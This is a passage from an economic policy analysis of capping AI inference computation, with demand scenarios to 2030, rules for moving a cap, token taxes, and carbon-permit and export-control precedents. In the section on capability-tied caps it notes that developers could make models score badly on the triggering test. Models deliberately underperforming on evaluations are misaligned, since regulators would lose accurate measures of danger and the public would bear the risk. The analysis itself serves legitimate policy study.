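| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated that software engineers could use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Capacity is enough for that whole range if prompts are short, but the upper part of the range far exceeds capacity for the longest prompts. Token use also seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for capacity. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts.

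How soon use would catch up with capacity depends heavily on how fast use grows. If the world was processing 5 billion tokens a second, as estimated, with eight prompt tokens for each output token, it was generating about 560 million output tokens a second. The chips could have generated 36 times as many. If use grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, use would catch up in a little over three years. If use instead grew 4.5-fold a year, as on Google's API, it would take about 13 years.

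Epoch AI calls the evidence imperfect, partly because the sizes of the models behind the tokens are unknown. Changing prices also affect how much people use. Better algorithms have opposing effects, since they make models of a given size more useful but also let smaller models replace them.

Prices are also better evidence of demand during a shortage than past use, because people can't use computation that doesn't exist. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, when falling hardware costs would normally have lowered it. If chips had been renting at cost before, and the elasticity of demand is between 0.5 and 1, people would have wanted 14 to 30 percent more computation at the old price than was available. Anthropic was also cutting customers' quotas at peak hours. The market was short of computation, but by much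 less than the gap between tenfold and 3.4-fold growth might suggest.

The leading developers have kept spending more on computation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. These are strong signs of demand, but some of the money pays for research and training, and the developers are spending in expectation of future sales.

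By October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers were also considering whether the supply of computation might outgrow demand. Li and Bye estimate that hardware produced through 2027 could run enough of today's best agents, working day and night, to match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could match the hours of 8 billion employees. Selling a fifth of the computation as inference at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually.

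The difference doesn't have to leave chips idle, because prices could fall and companies could use more of the capacity for research. But Li and Bye warn that there may be more agents than work for them. A shortage in 2026 could plausibly be followed by a glut a few years later, because companies order chips and buildings long before they know how much AI their customers will buy.

### A range for 2030

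A reasonable middle estimate is that capacity grows about 15 times in four years, with a range of 5 to 40. To reach 15, it might grow 2.5 times in 2027, when much of the supply is already planned, and then 2.2, 1.8 and 1.5 times in the next three years as money and power become harder to find.

The money for this growth looks attainable. Sales in 2030 would be about eight times those of 2026 and would cost around $1.6 to $2.8 trillion, allowing for cheaper hardware. Power is more doubtful, since AI would need roughly 175 gigawatts. Used around the clock, that would be about 1,500 terawatt-hours a year, about 50% more than the IEA expects all data centers to use. Growth might therefore be closer to the bottom of the range unless chip efficiency improves faster than it has so far or companies find power outside the grid.

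Inference would grow by the same factor as capacity if the chips' workload stayed the same. If inference's share of that workload rose from 50 to 70 percent and chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed instead of 30, it would grow by almost twice that factor, or 28 times in the middle case. But in a glut, chips would spend more time idle, and investors would probably cut orders before 2030.

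## Would a cap fixed today be looser or tighter by 2030?

Even under the lowest projection, the world's chips could run five times as much inference in 2030 as they did at the end of 2026. The example cap would prevent that extra capacity from being used for inference. How much this matters depends on how much of it people would want to use, and there are good arguments for both high and low demand.

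### The case for loosening

If people in 2030 still did exactly what they did with AI at the end of 2026, and FLOP per token at fixed quality fell threefold a year, that work would fit in 1/81 of the cap. New uses would have to take 80 times as much computation as the old ones to fill the rest. They would have to take four times as much if FLOP per token fell at the low rate of 1.5-fold a year, and about 4,100 times as much at the high rate of eightfold a year.

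Some costs have fallen even faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing about 10 cents to run on a set of competition math problems did roughly as well as models costing $1 had done three months earlier. Epoch AI expects small models to match today's best ones soon, so ordinary users could switch to them without getting worse answers. It thinks moving to smaller models has arguably already allowed token use to grow so fast.

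Demand might also respond weakly to lower prices. From its study of OpenRouter, a16z concludes that demand is inelastic overall, because many customers keep paying for expensive models they trust. This is weak evidence, since expensive models are usually better, so comparing models mixes the effects of price and quality. a16z also found that total use rose sharply for some very cheap models.

There were signs of spare computing capacity in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers see AI startups quietly trying to get rid of capacity. If developers already have more computation than they can use, a cap at the 2026 level might not restrict them much at first.

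### The case for tightening

People have used more computation for years even as models have become more efficient. The total capacity of the world's AI chips grew to 2.6 times its earlier level in the year to mid-2026, and the price of renting them was still rising in early 2026. If inference grew in line with capacity, a cap set at the mid-2025 level of use would have prevented about 60 percent of the inference people ran a year later, even after any savings from efficiency.

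The spread of agents and cheaper hardware are both likely to keep adding to demand.

Wiesner and colleagues go further and argue that even if hardware became another 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, people would probably put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use. In the demand model used earlier, if nothing but price changed, a 10-fold fall in hardware cost and a 1,000-fold fall in FLOP per token would raise the demand for computation only if the price elasticity were above 0.75. Electricity use would rise only if the elasticity were above 1, assuming the new chips also used a tenth of the energy per operation. Long-run elasticities in that range are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Wiesner and colleagues' conclusion could also hold at lower elasticities if AI became useful for many more things.

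### Tokens and FLOP per token

The two cases disagree about which of two quantities will change faster:

growth in FLOP demand = growth in tokens / fall in average FLOP per token

If tokens grow tenfold a year and the average FLOP per token falls threefold a year, demand for FLOP grows about 3.3-fold a year, or more than 120-fold in four years. If tokens grow only 4.5-fold a year, as on Google's API, and FLOP per token falls at the same rate, demand grows 1.5-fold a year, or about fivefold in four years.

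However, the threefold fall is for tokens of fixed quality, and the average token keeps getting better. Suppose half of all tokens come from models that need a third as many FLOP per token as last year's, while the other half come from better models as large as last year's. Average FLOP per token then falls by a factor of only 1.5. If the number of tokens grows tenfold, demand for FLOP would grow 6.7-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

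This shift appears large for some kinds of work in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Much of the progress therefore came with higher spending per question. For math and coding, the difference was smaller, roughly 15 to 20 percent.

Longer contexts also keep the average up, while caching lowers it. Based on the earlier comparison with chip supply, the average fell nearly fourfold on net if tokens grew tenfold in a year, but only 1.7-fold if they grew 4.5-fold.

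EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives a more recent example. From October to November, paid token use rose 79 percent, the average price per token fell 39 percent, and spending rose 8 percent. If the price of a FLOP and sellers' markups had stayed the same, computation would also have risen 8 percent, with about 40 percent fewer FLOP per token. But EconoTimes attributes the price drop to stronger competition. If sellers cut their markups, computation rose by more than 8 percent, possibly by nearly as much as token use.

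The same EconoTimes article reports that chip rental prices rose that month. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) also reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions over the year as a whole. This can happen when chips are scarce and models are quickly becoming more efficient, because each FLOP becomes more valuable while each token becomes cheaper. But the rise in rents that EconoTimes reports is hard to reconcile with the fall that The Information describes. The two reports may cover different chips or contract lengths, and a few weeks of rising or falling rents would be weak evidence about 2030.

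### Where the answer flips

The demand model separates the growth caused by lower prices from the growth that would happen anyway:

yearly growth in FLOP demand = G × h^e × a^(e−1)

G is yearly growth in demand from causes other than price, such as better agents. Each year, the hardware cost per FLOP falls by a factor of h, and the FLOP per token at fixed quality falls by a factor of a. The price elasticity of demand is e.

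With h = 1.4, a = 3 and e = 0.5, lower prices and better efficiency together cut FLOP demand by about 32 percent a year. The cap then loosens only if demand from other causes grows by less than about 46 percent a year (G < 1.46). With e = 1.1 and G = 3 instead, FLOP demand rises to about 4.8 times its previous level each year, so the cap tightens.

For h = 1.4, the table gives the value of G at which FLOP demand stays constant. If G is below that value, the example cap never binds after its first day.

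| Elasticity | a = 1.5 | a = 3 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 2.25 | 4.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.46 | 2.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The first two rows use short-run elasticities, so the other three matter more for a cap meant to last until 2030. If the long-run elasticity is 1, demand from other causes would have to shrink by 29 percent a year to keep the cap slack, however fast models become more efficient. If the elasticity is 0.7, the bottom of the long-run range, the cap would stay slack even if that demand grew by 10 percent a year at the middle rate of efficiency gains, or by 47 percent at the high rate.

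Recent growth was well above the limits in the table. If prices covered costs and FLOP demand grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, then with a = 3, G was about 3.8 for an elasticity of 0.5, 1.9 for an elasticity of 1, and 0.9 for an elasticity of 1.5, each 2.6 times the corresponding limit. Whatever the elasticity, G would have to fall by more than 60 percent before a fixed cap stopped tightening, unless the trend in efficiency or hardware costs also changed.

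Under a binding cap, the price users pay per token rises only if G is larger than a. With a = 3 and e = 0.5, the cap is slack if G is below 1.46. If G is between 1.46 and 3, the cap binds more tightly every year but tokens still get cheaper. If G is above 3, tokens get more expensive.

### Six scenarios

The scenarios below start at the end of 2026 with demand equal to the cap, run for four years and use h = 1.4. Unmet demand is in multiples of the cap. Token prices and tokens served are relative to 2026 at fixed quality.

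| Scenario | G | e | a | Unmet demand | Token price | Tokens served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3 | None | 1/310 | 37 times |
| Very fast efficiency gains | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | None | 1/16,000 | 2,000 times |
| Demand levels off | 2.5, then 1.8, 1.2 and 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.7 | 1/48 | 81 times |
| Middle case | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 1/16 | 81 times |
| Slow efficiency gains | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 60 | 3.2 times | 5 times |
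| Agent boom | 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 550 | Unchanged | 81 times |

In the first two scenarios, people use a little under half the cap in 2030. Both require elasticity to stay near the middle of the short-run range for four years. The first also requires other causes of demand to add only 20 percent a year, and the second requires efficiency gains that would be very hard to sustain. These outcomes are possible but look less likely than a binding cap.

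The middle case assumes G falls somewhat from its recent value, which is about 1.9 for an elasticity of 1. Demand without a cap would then be 19 times its 2026 level, close to the estimated 15-fold growth in chip capacity. Under the cap, users would get 81 times as many tokens as in 2026, at a sixteenth of the price per token. If tokens were sold at cost, users would want nearly 1,600 times as many as in 2026. A FLOP would sell for 19 times what it costs to provide. If hardware costs fell by a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 a year instead of 1.4, unmet demand would be 13 or 25 times the cap, respectively. The token price would be the same in each case, because hardware cost doesn't affect it when the cap binds.

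Changing the rate of efficiency gains in the middle case leaves unmet demand at 18, since the elasticity is 1, but it changes the number of tokens served and their price. At the low rate, the number of tokens served is 5 times the 2026 level and the token price is the same as in 2026. At the high rate, the number served is about 4,100 times the 2026 level and the price is about 1/800 of what it was.

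When demand levels off, the cap tightens and then begins to loosen. Demand reaches about 4.1 times the cap at the end of 2029 and falls to 3.7 times a year later. The market price of a FLOP drops from 7.4 to 6.5 times its cost. If G then stayed at 1, the cap would stop binding after about 14 more years.

The agent boom scenario is useful mainly as an extreme case. No plausible amount of construction could supply 550 times as much inference by 2030, so prices would rise far above cost even without a cap. The limit on chips would account for much of that shortage. Demand also exceeds what the world could likely supply in the slow-efficiency scenario.

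The last column is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to limit what AI can do. The cap permits more AI work in every scenario, including those in which users face severe shortages. Training thresholds have a similar problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that regulators would have to lower a training threshold once developers could train a dangerous model below it.

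### Would a cap speed up work on saving FLOP?

The scenarios treat the rate of efficiency gains as fixed, but a cap could change it. In the middle case, about 95 percent of the price of a FLOP in 2030 is scarcity price, so companies would have a strong reason to find ways to use fewer. Epoch AI likewise expects a shortage of computation to make companies focus more on serving models efficiently.

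However, companies already have a strong reason to save computation. In the middle case, customers spend the same total on tokens with or without the cap, because the elasticity is 1. A method that cuts FLOP per token by 1 percent would therefore save the industry about 1 percent of that total either way. But the cap changes which methods are worth developing. Without it, engineers can save just as much money through faster memory, fuller use of chips or lower-precision arithmetic. Under the cap, these methods reduce only the hardware cost, which is about 5 percent of the price of a FLOP. A cap might therefore shift research toward cutting FLOP per token more than it increases the total amount of research.

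This incentive also weakens as it reduces demand for FLOP. If new methods brought demand below the cap, the scarcity price would fall to zero and companies would have no more reason to save FLOP than without a cap.

Chinese developers offer a partial test of whether algorithmic progress continues when computing power is limited, since American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and the computing power of the hardware used to run them. About half the innovations would still have been possible if each developer had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total computation used to train the 2019 model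 GPT-2. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for its model. That count may overstate DeepSeek's role, since developers tend to cite their own work. It also doesn't show that the shortage of chips caused the innovations. Barnett thinks strong caps could plausibly push researchers toward methods that suit small amounts of computation, but the study covers years when the leading developers had plenty of computation.

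Export controls also differ from a cap on operations. They make chips scarce, so developers try to get more from each chip. DeepSeek's latent attention, for example, reduces the load on memory but adds operations, a trade that a FLOP cap would have discouraged. Its mixtures of experts are more relevant because they save operations. So the Chinese experience shows that developers can make good models with limited hardware, but not how much faster FLOP per token would fall under a cap.

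### AI research under a fixed cap

AI models increasingly do AI research, and the example cap would limit the computation they use for it. Tadepalli models the amount of automated research as a function of the inference computation available and how much research each unit of computation produces. Better algorithms increase the research produced per unit, so the number of automated researchers can grow even if computation is fixed.

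Whether progress then speeds up depends partly on the returns to research. Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff, both measured in logarithms:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

If the result is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, which supplies more than enough automated research for the next doubling. If it is below 1, each round of progress is harder to achieve than the last. The range of research tasks that models can do must also keep growing, or the work left to people will limit progress. A similar ratio for that condition is 3.45, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

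The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the efficiency ratio is above or below 1. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of a runaway acceleration. The model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, but it shows that efficiency gains need not slow just because inference computation stops growing.

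Under the example cap, automated researchers would also have to share the same FLOP with customers. Since customers would be paying 19 times what the FLOP cost to provide, a company might well sell its allowance to them instead of running more automated researchers. It might also do the reverse if it thought a more efficient model would be worth more than the lost sales.

### Would a cap slow research and investment?

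A more pessimistic view is that new algorithms depend on growing computation for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the main bottleneck and that new ideas get harder to find. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic progress eventually becomes proportional to that of experimental computation, so if experimental computation grows half as fast, algorithmic progress eventually does too.

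They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computation grows more slowly after about 2028. The slowdown would delay AI's ability to complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50 percent success rate, from 2029 to 2033. This result depends on the assumption that automated researchers can't make up for scarce experiments, which is nearly the opposite of what Tadepalli assumes. It also concerns computation for research and training, most of which the example cap doesn't restrict.

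Scale may also matter because some algorithmic advances save more computation in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with older and newer methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the training computation of a typical notable model in 2023, gives an early version of the transformer a 352-fold advantage. That is a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The researchers warn that limits on the growth of computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because developers may not notice an idea's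 value until they try it at scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting shortage of computation, researchers might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress favored large training runs, but developers then expected each run to be bigger than the last, so it may not be a good guide to what they would discover under a permanent limit.

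An inference cap doesn't directly limit training runs or most experiments, though it would limit reinforcement learning if the law counted the model's trial answers as inference. The cap could even lead to more training runs and experiments, because companies that had already bought more chips than it let them use for inference could use the rest for training.

The cap could still reduce the money available for research, but it might not. In the middle case, customers spend five times as much on tokens in 2030 as in 2026, with or without the cap, while the capped industry needs far fewer chips. If demand levels off, the cap raises spending by about 75 percent, because scarcity pushes prices up more than it reduces use. In the agent boom, the cap cuts spending by about 44 percent. AI developers would receive the extra profit if the government gave them allowances for free, but the government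 would collect most of it if it auctioned the allowances.

Chipmakers would be more likely to lose. Their sales for inference would fall to little more than replacements, which might slow hardware improvement. If hardware costs fell by a factor of 1.1 a year instead of 1.4, unmet demand in the middle case would be about 6 times the cap instead of 18. Users would still get the same tokens at the same price.

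Slower progress in algorithms would hurt users much more. In the middle case, if FLOP per token fell twofold a year instead of threefold, users would get 16 times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2026, instead of 81 times, and pay about a third of the 2026 price instead of a sixteenth. With a fourfold fall each year, they would get 256 times as many at about a fiftieth of the price. Unmet demand would be 18 times the cap either way. In the weak-demand scenario, a twofold annual fall would be enough to bring demand back up to the cap.

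## At what level should a cap be set, and how should it move?

A government that expects a cap at present use to tighten could start with a higher one. Headroom, the room between present use and the cap, lasts for:

years until the cap binds = ln(cap / present use) / ln(yearly growth in demand)

A cap at ten times present use binds after about 1.9 years if demand for FLOP grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate calculated earlier for tenfold growth in tokens. It binds after about 3.2 years if demand grows 2.05-fold a year, close to the middle-case rate for 2030.

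| Cap, as a multiple of present use | Demand grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.05-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 5.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 11.4 years | 6.4 years | 3.9 years |

Demand takes as long to grow from ten to a hundred as from one to ten, so each tenfold increase in the cap delays the point at which demand reaches it by the same amount of time.

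Headroom also depends on measuring present use correctly, and current estimates could be several times too high or too low. If the world already runs three times as much inference as the government thinks, a cap meant to be ten times present use is really only 3.3 times present use. With use growing 2.05-fold a year, the cap would bind after 1.7 years instead of 3.2.

For much of that time, the supply of chips may be the real limit. On the middle estimate of supply, capacity reaches ten times its 2026 level around the end of 2029. Until then, a tenfold cap would prevent almost nothing that the world's chips could do. AI would also become more efficient. After 3.2 years at the middle rate of efficiency gains, a tenfold cap would allow about 340 times as much AI work as people got in 2026, which is a loose limit for a government trying to restrict what AI can do.

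### Five ways to move the cap

The table compares five cap rules in the middle case of the earlier scenarios, where demand would grow about 19-fold by 2030 without a cap. Every cap starts at 1 at the end of 2026. "AI work" means tokens of fixed quality.

| Rule | Cap in 2030 | Price of a FLOP / its cost | AI work, relative to 2026 | Token price, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | None | 1 | 1,600 times | 1/310 |
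| Fixed level | 1 | 19 | 81 times | 1/16 |
| Rises 40 percent a year | 3.8 | 5 | 310 times | 1/61 |
| Falls threefold a year as algorithms improve | 1/81 | 1,600 | Unchanged | 5 times |
| Halves whenever AI can do tasks ten times as long | 1/8 | 160 | 10 times | 1/2 |
| Releases permits when a FLOP sells for four times its cost | 4.9 | 4 | 390 times | 1/78 |

Lawmakers can set a fixed cap without forecasting demand, but its effect depends on how much demand grows. If demand grows faster than they expected, users face high prices or queues. If demand is too weak to reach the cap, the cap does nothing to protect the people who were counting on it.

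Raising the cap on a schedule lets companies plan their investments. A rise of 40 percent a year matches the recent improvement in leading chips' energy efficiency, so it would hold the electricity used for inference roughly constant. But the schedule can be mistimed. In the scenario where demand levels off, it would be 2.3 at the end of 2027, when the cap is 1.4. By the end of 2030, demand would be 3.7 and the cap 3.8. Users would face shortages for three years, and then the cap would keep rising without limiting use.

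Lowering the cap threefold a year would hold the amount of AI work constant if FLOP per token also fell threefold a year. If it fell eightfold, users would get about 50 times as much AI work in 2030 as in 2026, and the people the cap was meant to protect would bear the consequences. If it fell only 1.5-fold, AI work would shrink to a sixteenth of its 2026 level. The rule would also be very hard to enforce because cheating would be so profitable. Even in the weak-demand scenario, a FLOP would sell for more than 1,300 times its cost by 2030.

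A cap tied to capability needs a test. Suppose the cap halves each time the length of cyber tasks that AI can do grows tenfold. If that length keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it grows about 1,200-fold in four years, so the cap halves three times. This assumes that the test tracks the danger. Developers would have a reason to make their models score badly, and if they succeeded, the cap would be too high and the public would bear the risk. The rule also distributes the burden oddly, because one company's progress in AI hacking would reduce the computation available to hospitals.

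The last rule limits the harm to users from a wrong forecast. If demand grew as in the slow-efficiency scenario, the regulator would release permits until the cap reached about 15. People worried about the total amount of AI would then bear the consequences of the error, unless the law also limited the releases. The regulator would also have to choose the trigger carefully, because hardware gets cheaper. A trigger fixed in dollars at four times the 2026 cost would be about 15 times the 2030 cost, and it would raise the cap by only 27 percent in the middle case.

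*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) notes that, in theory, combining a price with limits on quantity must do better on average than a price or a quantity alone, because each of those is a special case of the combination. That advantage depends on the regulator choosing the trigger and the limits well.

### When the case for raising and the case for lowering both get stronger

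A fixed cap can cost users more each year while permitting more AI work each year. When the elasticity is 1, the net value that the cap prevents is:

yearly loss = S × (ln(D/C) − 1 + C/D)

Here S is yearly spending on tokens, D is again demand at cost, and C is again the cap. In the middle case, the loss is about a third of what customers spent on AI in 2026 after one year, and about ten times that spending after four. The AI work allowed under the cap is 3 times its 2026 level after one year and 81 times after four.

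Users would therefore have a stronger economic case for raising the cap in 2030 than in 2027, and people who fear what AI can do would have a stronger case for lowering it. The two sides could disagree even if they accepted all the same numbers, so a government could not choose between them unless it had decided what the cap was for.

MIRI faced a similar choice when setting a limit on training compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a threshold set too low would waste a lot of value, one set too high would be very dangerous, and nobody knows how high is too high. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI therefore set its limit at about a quarter of its estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training compute.

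Algorithmic progress is another reason for caution. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a model trained at the limit would be more capable. With an inference cap, if FLOP per token falls threefold a year, a two-year delay between drafting and taking effect would allow nine times more AI work than intended.

However, the same caution would be much more disruptive if a government applied it to inference. MIRI's low training threshold takes away no existing service, whereas an inference cap at a quarter of present use would remove three quarters of that use. An inference cap alone would also leave research on algorithms unrestricted, unlike MIRI's agreement.

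Exemptions could reduce the burden on users. MIRI suggests exemptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But if exempt uses took 5 percent of inference in 2026 and grew as fast as other uses in the middle case, by 2030 they would need nearly as much computation as the entire example cap.

### When a tax would do better than a cap

With perfect information, a regulator could get the same result from a tax or a cap. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which does better when the regulator doesn't know the costs in advance and can't adjust the policy immediately. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is:

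Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

When the formula is applied to AI, the good being produced is avoided computation. Its cost is the value that users give up, and its benefit is the harm that society avoids. C″ is how quickly the cost of avoiding one more FLOP rises as people avoid more of them. B″ is how quickly the benefit of avoiding one more FLOP changes, and it is negative because the first FLOP avoided prevent the most harm. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the cost of avoiding one more FLOP.

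Suppose σ² is 1 and C″ is 2. If B″ is −1, Δ is 1/8 and a tax does better. If B″ is −4, Δ is −1/4 and a cap does better. In general, a cap does better when the harm from an extra FLOP changes faster than its value to users.

If the harm is pollution from power stations, a tax looks better than a cap. Weitzman explains that climate damage depends on all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and a few years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to that. Each extra ton therefore does about the same damage whatever the year's total. Each extra FLOP should also do about the same damage, though a tax on emissions would target the harm more directly than a tax on computation.

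A cap looks better than a price if the danger rises suddenly once the world runs more than some amount of AI. Weitzman finds that prices work badly near such a threshold, because even a small miscalculation does a lot of harm. But the threshold for AI would presumably depend on how much work the systems can do, and that amount rises even if the FLOP cap stays fixed, so the cap would hold the wrong quantity steady. The argument for a cap is also weaker if we don't know where the threshold is, because the expected harm then rises gradually.

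Elastic demand is another reason to prefer a cap to a tax. If the price is 10 percent lower than the regulator intended, people use 23 percent too much computation when the elasticity is 2, but only 5 percent too much when it is 0.5. So the elastic demand that produces a Jevons effect also makes a tax riskier. Weitzman thought planners would often prefer to set quantities for this kind of reason, because a badly chosen price can lead to disaster in more situations than a badly chosen quantity.

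A footnote in the 1974 paper may matter even more for AI. It shows that a cap gains an advantage over a tax when the cost and the benefit of cutting back tend to rise together. A sudden improvement in AI agents would make each FLOP more valuable to users and perhaps more dangerous to everyone else. Under a tax, people would then use much more computation just when the danger had increased.

### Taxes on tokens

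Current proposals for AI taxes mostly aim to raise money. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on August 6. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level. The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

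The bill contains a rule that adjusts automatically in response to unemployment. A government could adjust an inference cap the same way if the cap were meant to slow job losses, but it would have to work out how much of a rise in unemployment was due to AI.

Supporters argue that AI could shrink labor income, which now provides most government revenue. Labor accounts for about three quarters of US federal tax revenue, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Korinek and Lockwood consider a token tax sensible when consumers pay it like a sales tax, but they would exempt businesses. They oppose taxing computation itself, which they compare to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution."

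*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) adds that governments could collect a token tax where customers live, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too. Cloud companies already record much of what runs on their machines and could check what AI developers report. If that failed, the tax office could charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors could inspect the model itself.

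Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP, although they would accept a mixture. In their example, a developer halves the FLOP needed to write the code for a website. The job replaces as much human work as before, but a FLOP tax on it falls by half, while a token tax stays the same. This is a good argument for taxing tokens if the tax is meant to track the work AI replaces. If the tax is meant to save electricity, the lower FLOP tax is an advantage because it rewards the developer for using less.

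The main practical objection is that tokens are a poor unit. According to a summary in The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman responded to a token-tax proposal by the investor Mark Cuban by pointing out that a million tokens might be spam or valuable legal analysis. The same text also takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the language problem and suggest different rates for different languages and models. They offer no ready solution for companies that run open models on their own machines. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax such a company if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, according to his office.

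A fixed tax per token becomes larger relative to the price as prices fall. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10. If the pre-tax price then falls 4.2-fold a year, as the middle rates imply, it reaches about 3 cents after four years, and the tax is 31 times the price. A percentage tax, like the one in the House bill, avoids this problem. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher of token value and revenue also stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

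A low percentage tax would hardly affect total computation. With an elasticity of 1, a 2 percent tax cuts use by about 2 percent, and in the middle case, growth in demand offsets that cut in about ten days. Holding demand to the example cap in 2030 would require a tax of around 1,800 percent. A tax that exempted businesses would also leave most of the growth from agents untaxed.

The economist Simon Johnson sees a tax on computation as a way to slow automation, according to Cato Institute (2026), which disputes that AI is shifting income from workers to owners of capital. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* describes a conflict between slowing AI and raising revenue. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

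### Carbon permits and ceilings on chips

Governments have set quantity limits under uncertain growth before. Europe's carbon market had an early surplus of permits, which became worse because companies could not carry the first permits past 2007, and the price fell almost to zero. Companies could save permits issued from 2008 onward, but a recession cut industrial output, and by 2013 they held around 2 billion unused permits, enough to cover more than a year's emissions.

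Since 2019, the European Union has used a reserve to adjust the supply of carbon permits by formula. When the surplus exceeds 833 million permits, the EU holds back some of the permits it would have auctioned. When the surplus drops below 400 million, it releases permits from the reserve. The formula uses only a count of unused permits, so regulators don't have to forecast demand or estimate its elasticity.

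An AI regulator could copy the formula, but a surplus would behave differently. In the middle case, demand more than doubles every year, so even a cap at twice present use has no surplus left after about a year. Saved permits would be the larger problem. Suppose present use is 1 unit a year, the cap is 10 units, and demand over four years is 1, 2.1, 4.4 and 9.3 units. Companies could save permits for about 23 units over that period. In the fifth year they could run 19 units, nearly double the cap, without running short of permits.

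Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save allowances in this way. That may be harmless if the aim is to limit electricity use over a decade, but it defeats a cap meant to keep AI below a dangerous level at every moment. In Weitzman's two-period model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than letting companies save and borrow permits. Christoph, who favors permits for AI training, warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with carbon, since computation is not itself harmful.

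A closer precedent for limiting computing power is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It exempted close allies and let most other countries each import advanced chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 counts as about 15,800. Countries that signed security agreements with the United States could import twice as much, and approved companies had separate allowances.

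These ceilings were fixed numbers. Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2025. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that uses its whole ceiling will have only about 0.04 percent by the end of 2027.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, so nobody learned whether the ceilings would work. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. A worldwide inference cap with national quotas would probably provoke the same complaint. A single world cap with permits that anyone could buy would avoid ranking countries, but the richest buyers would get most of the computation.

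### Reviewing and ending a cap

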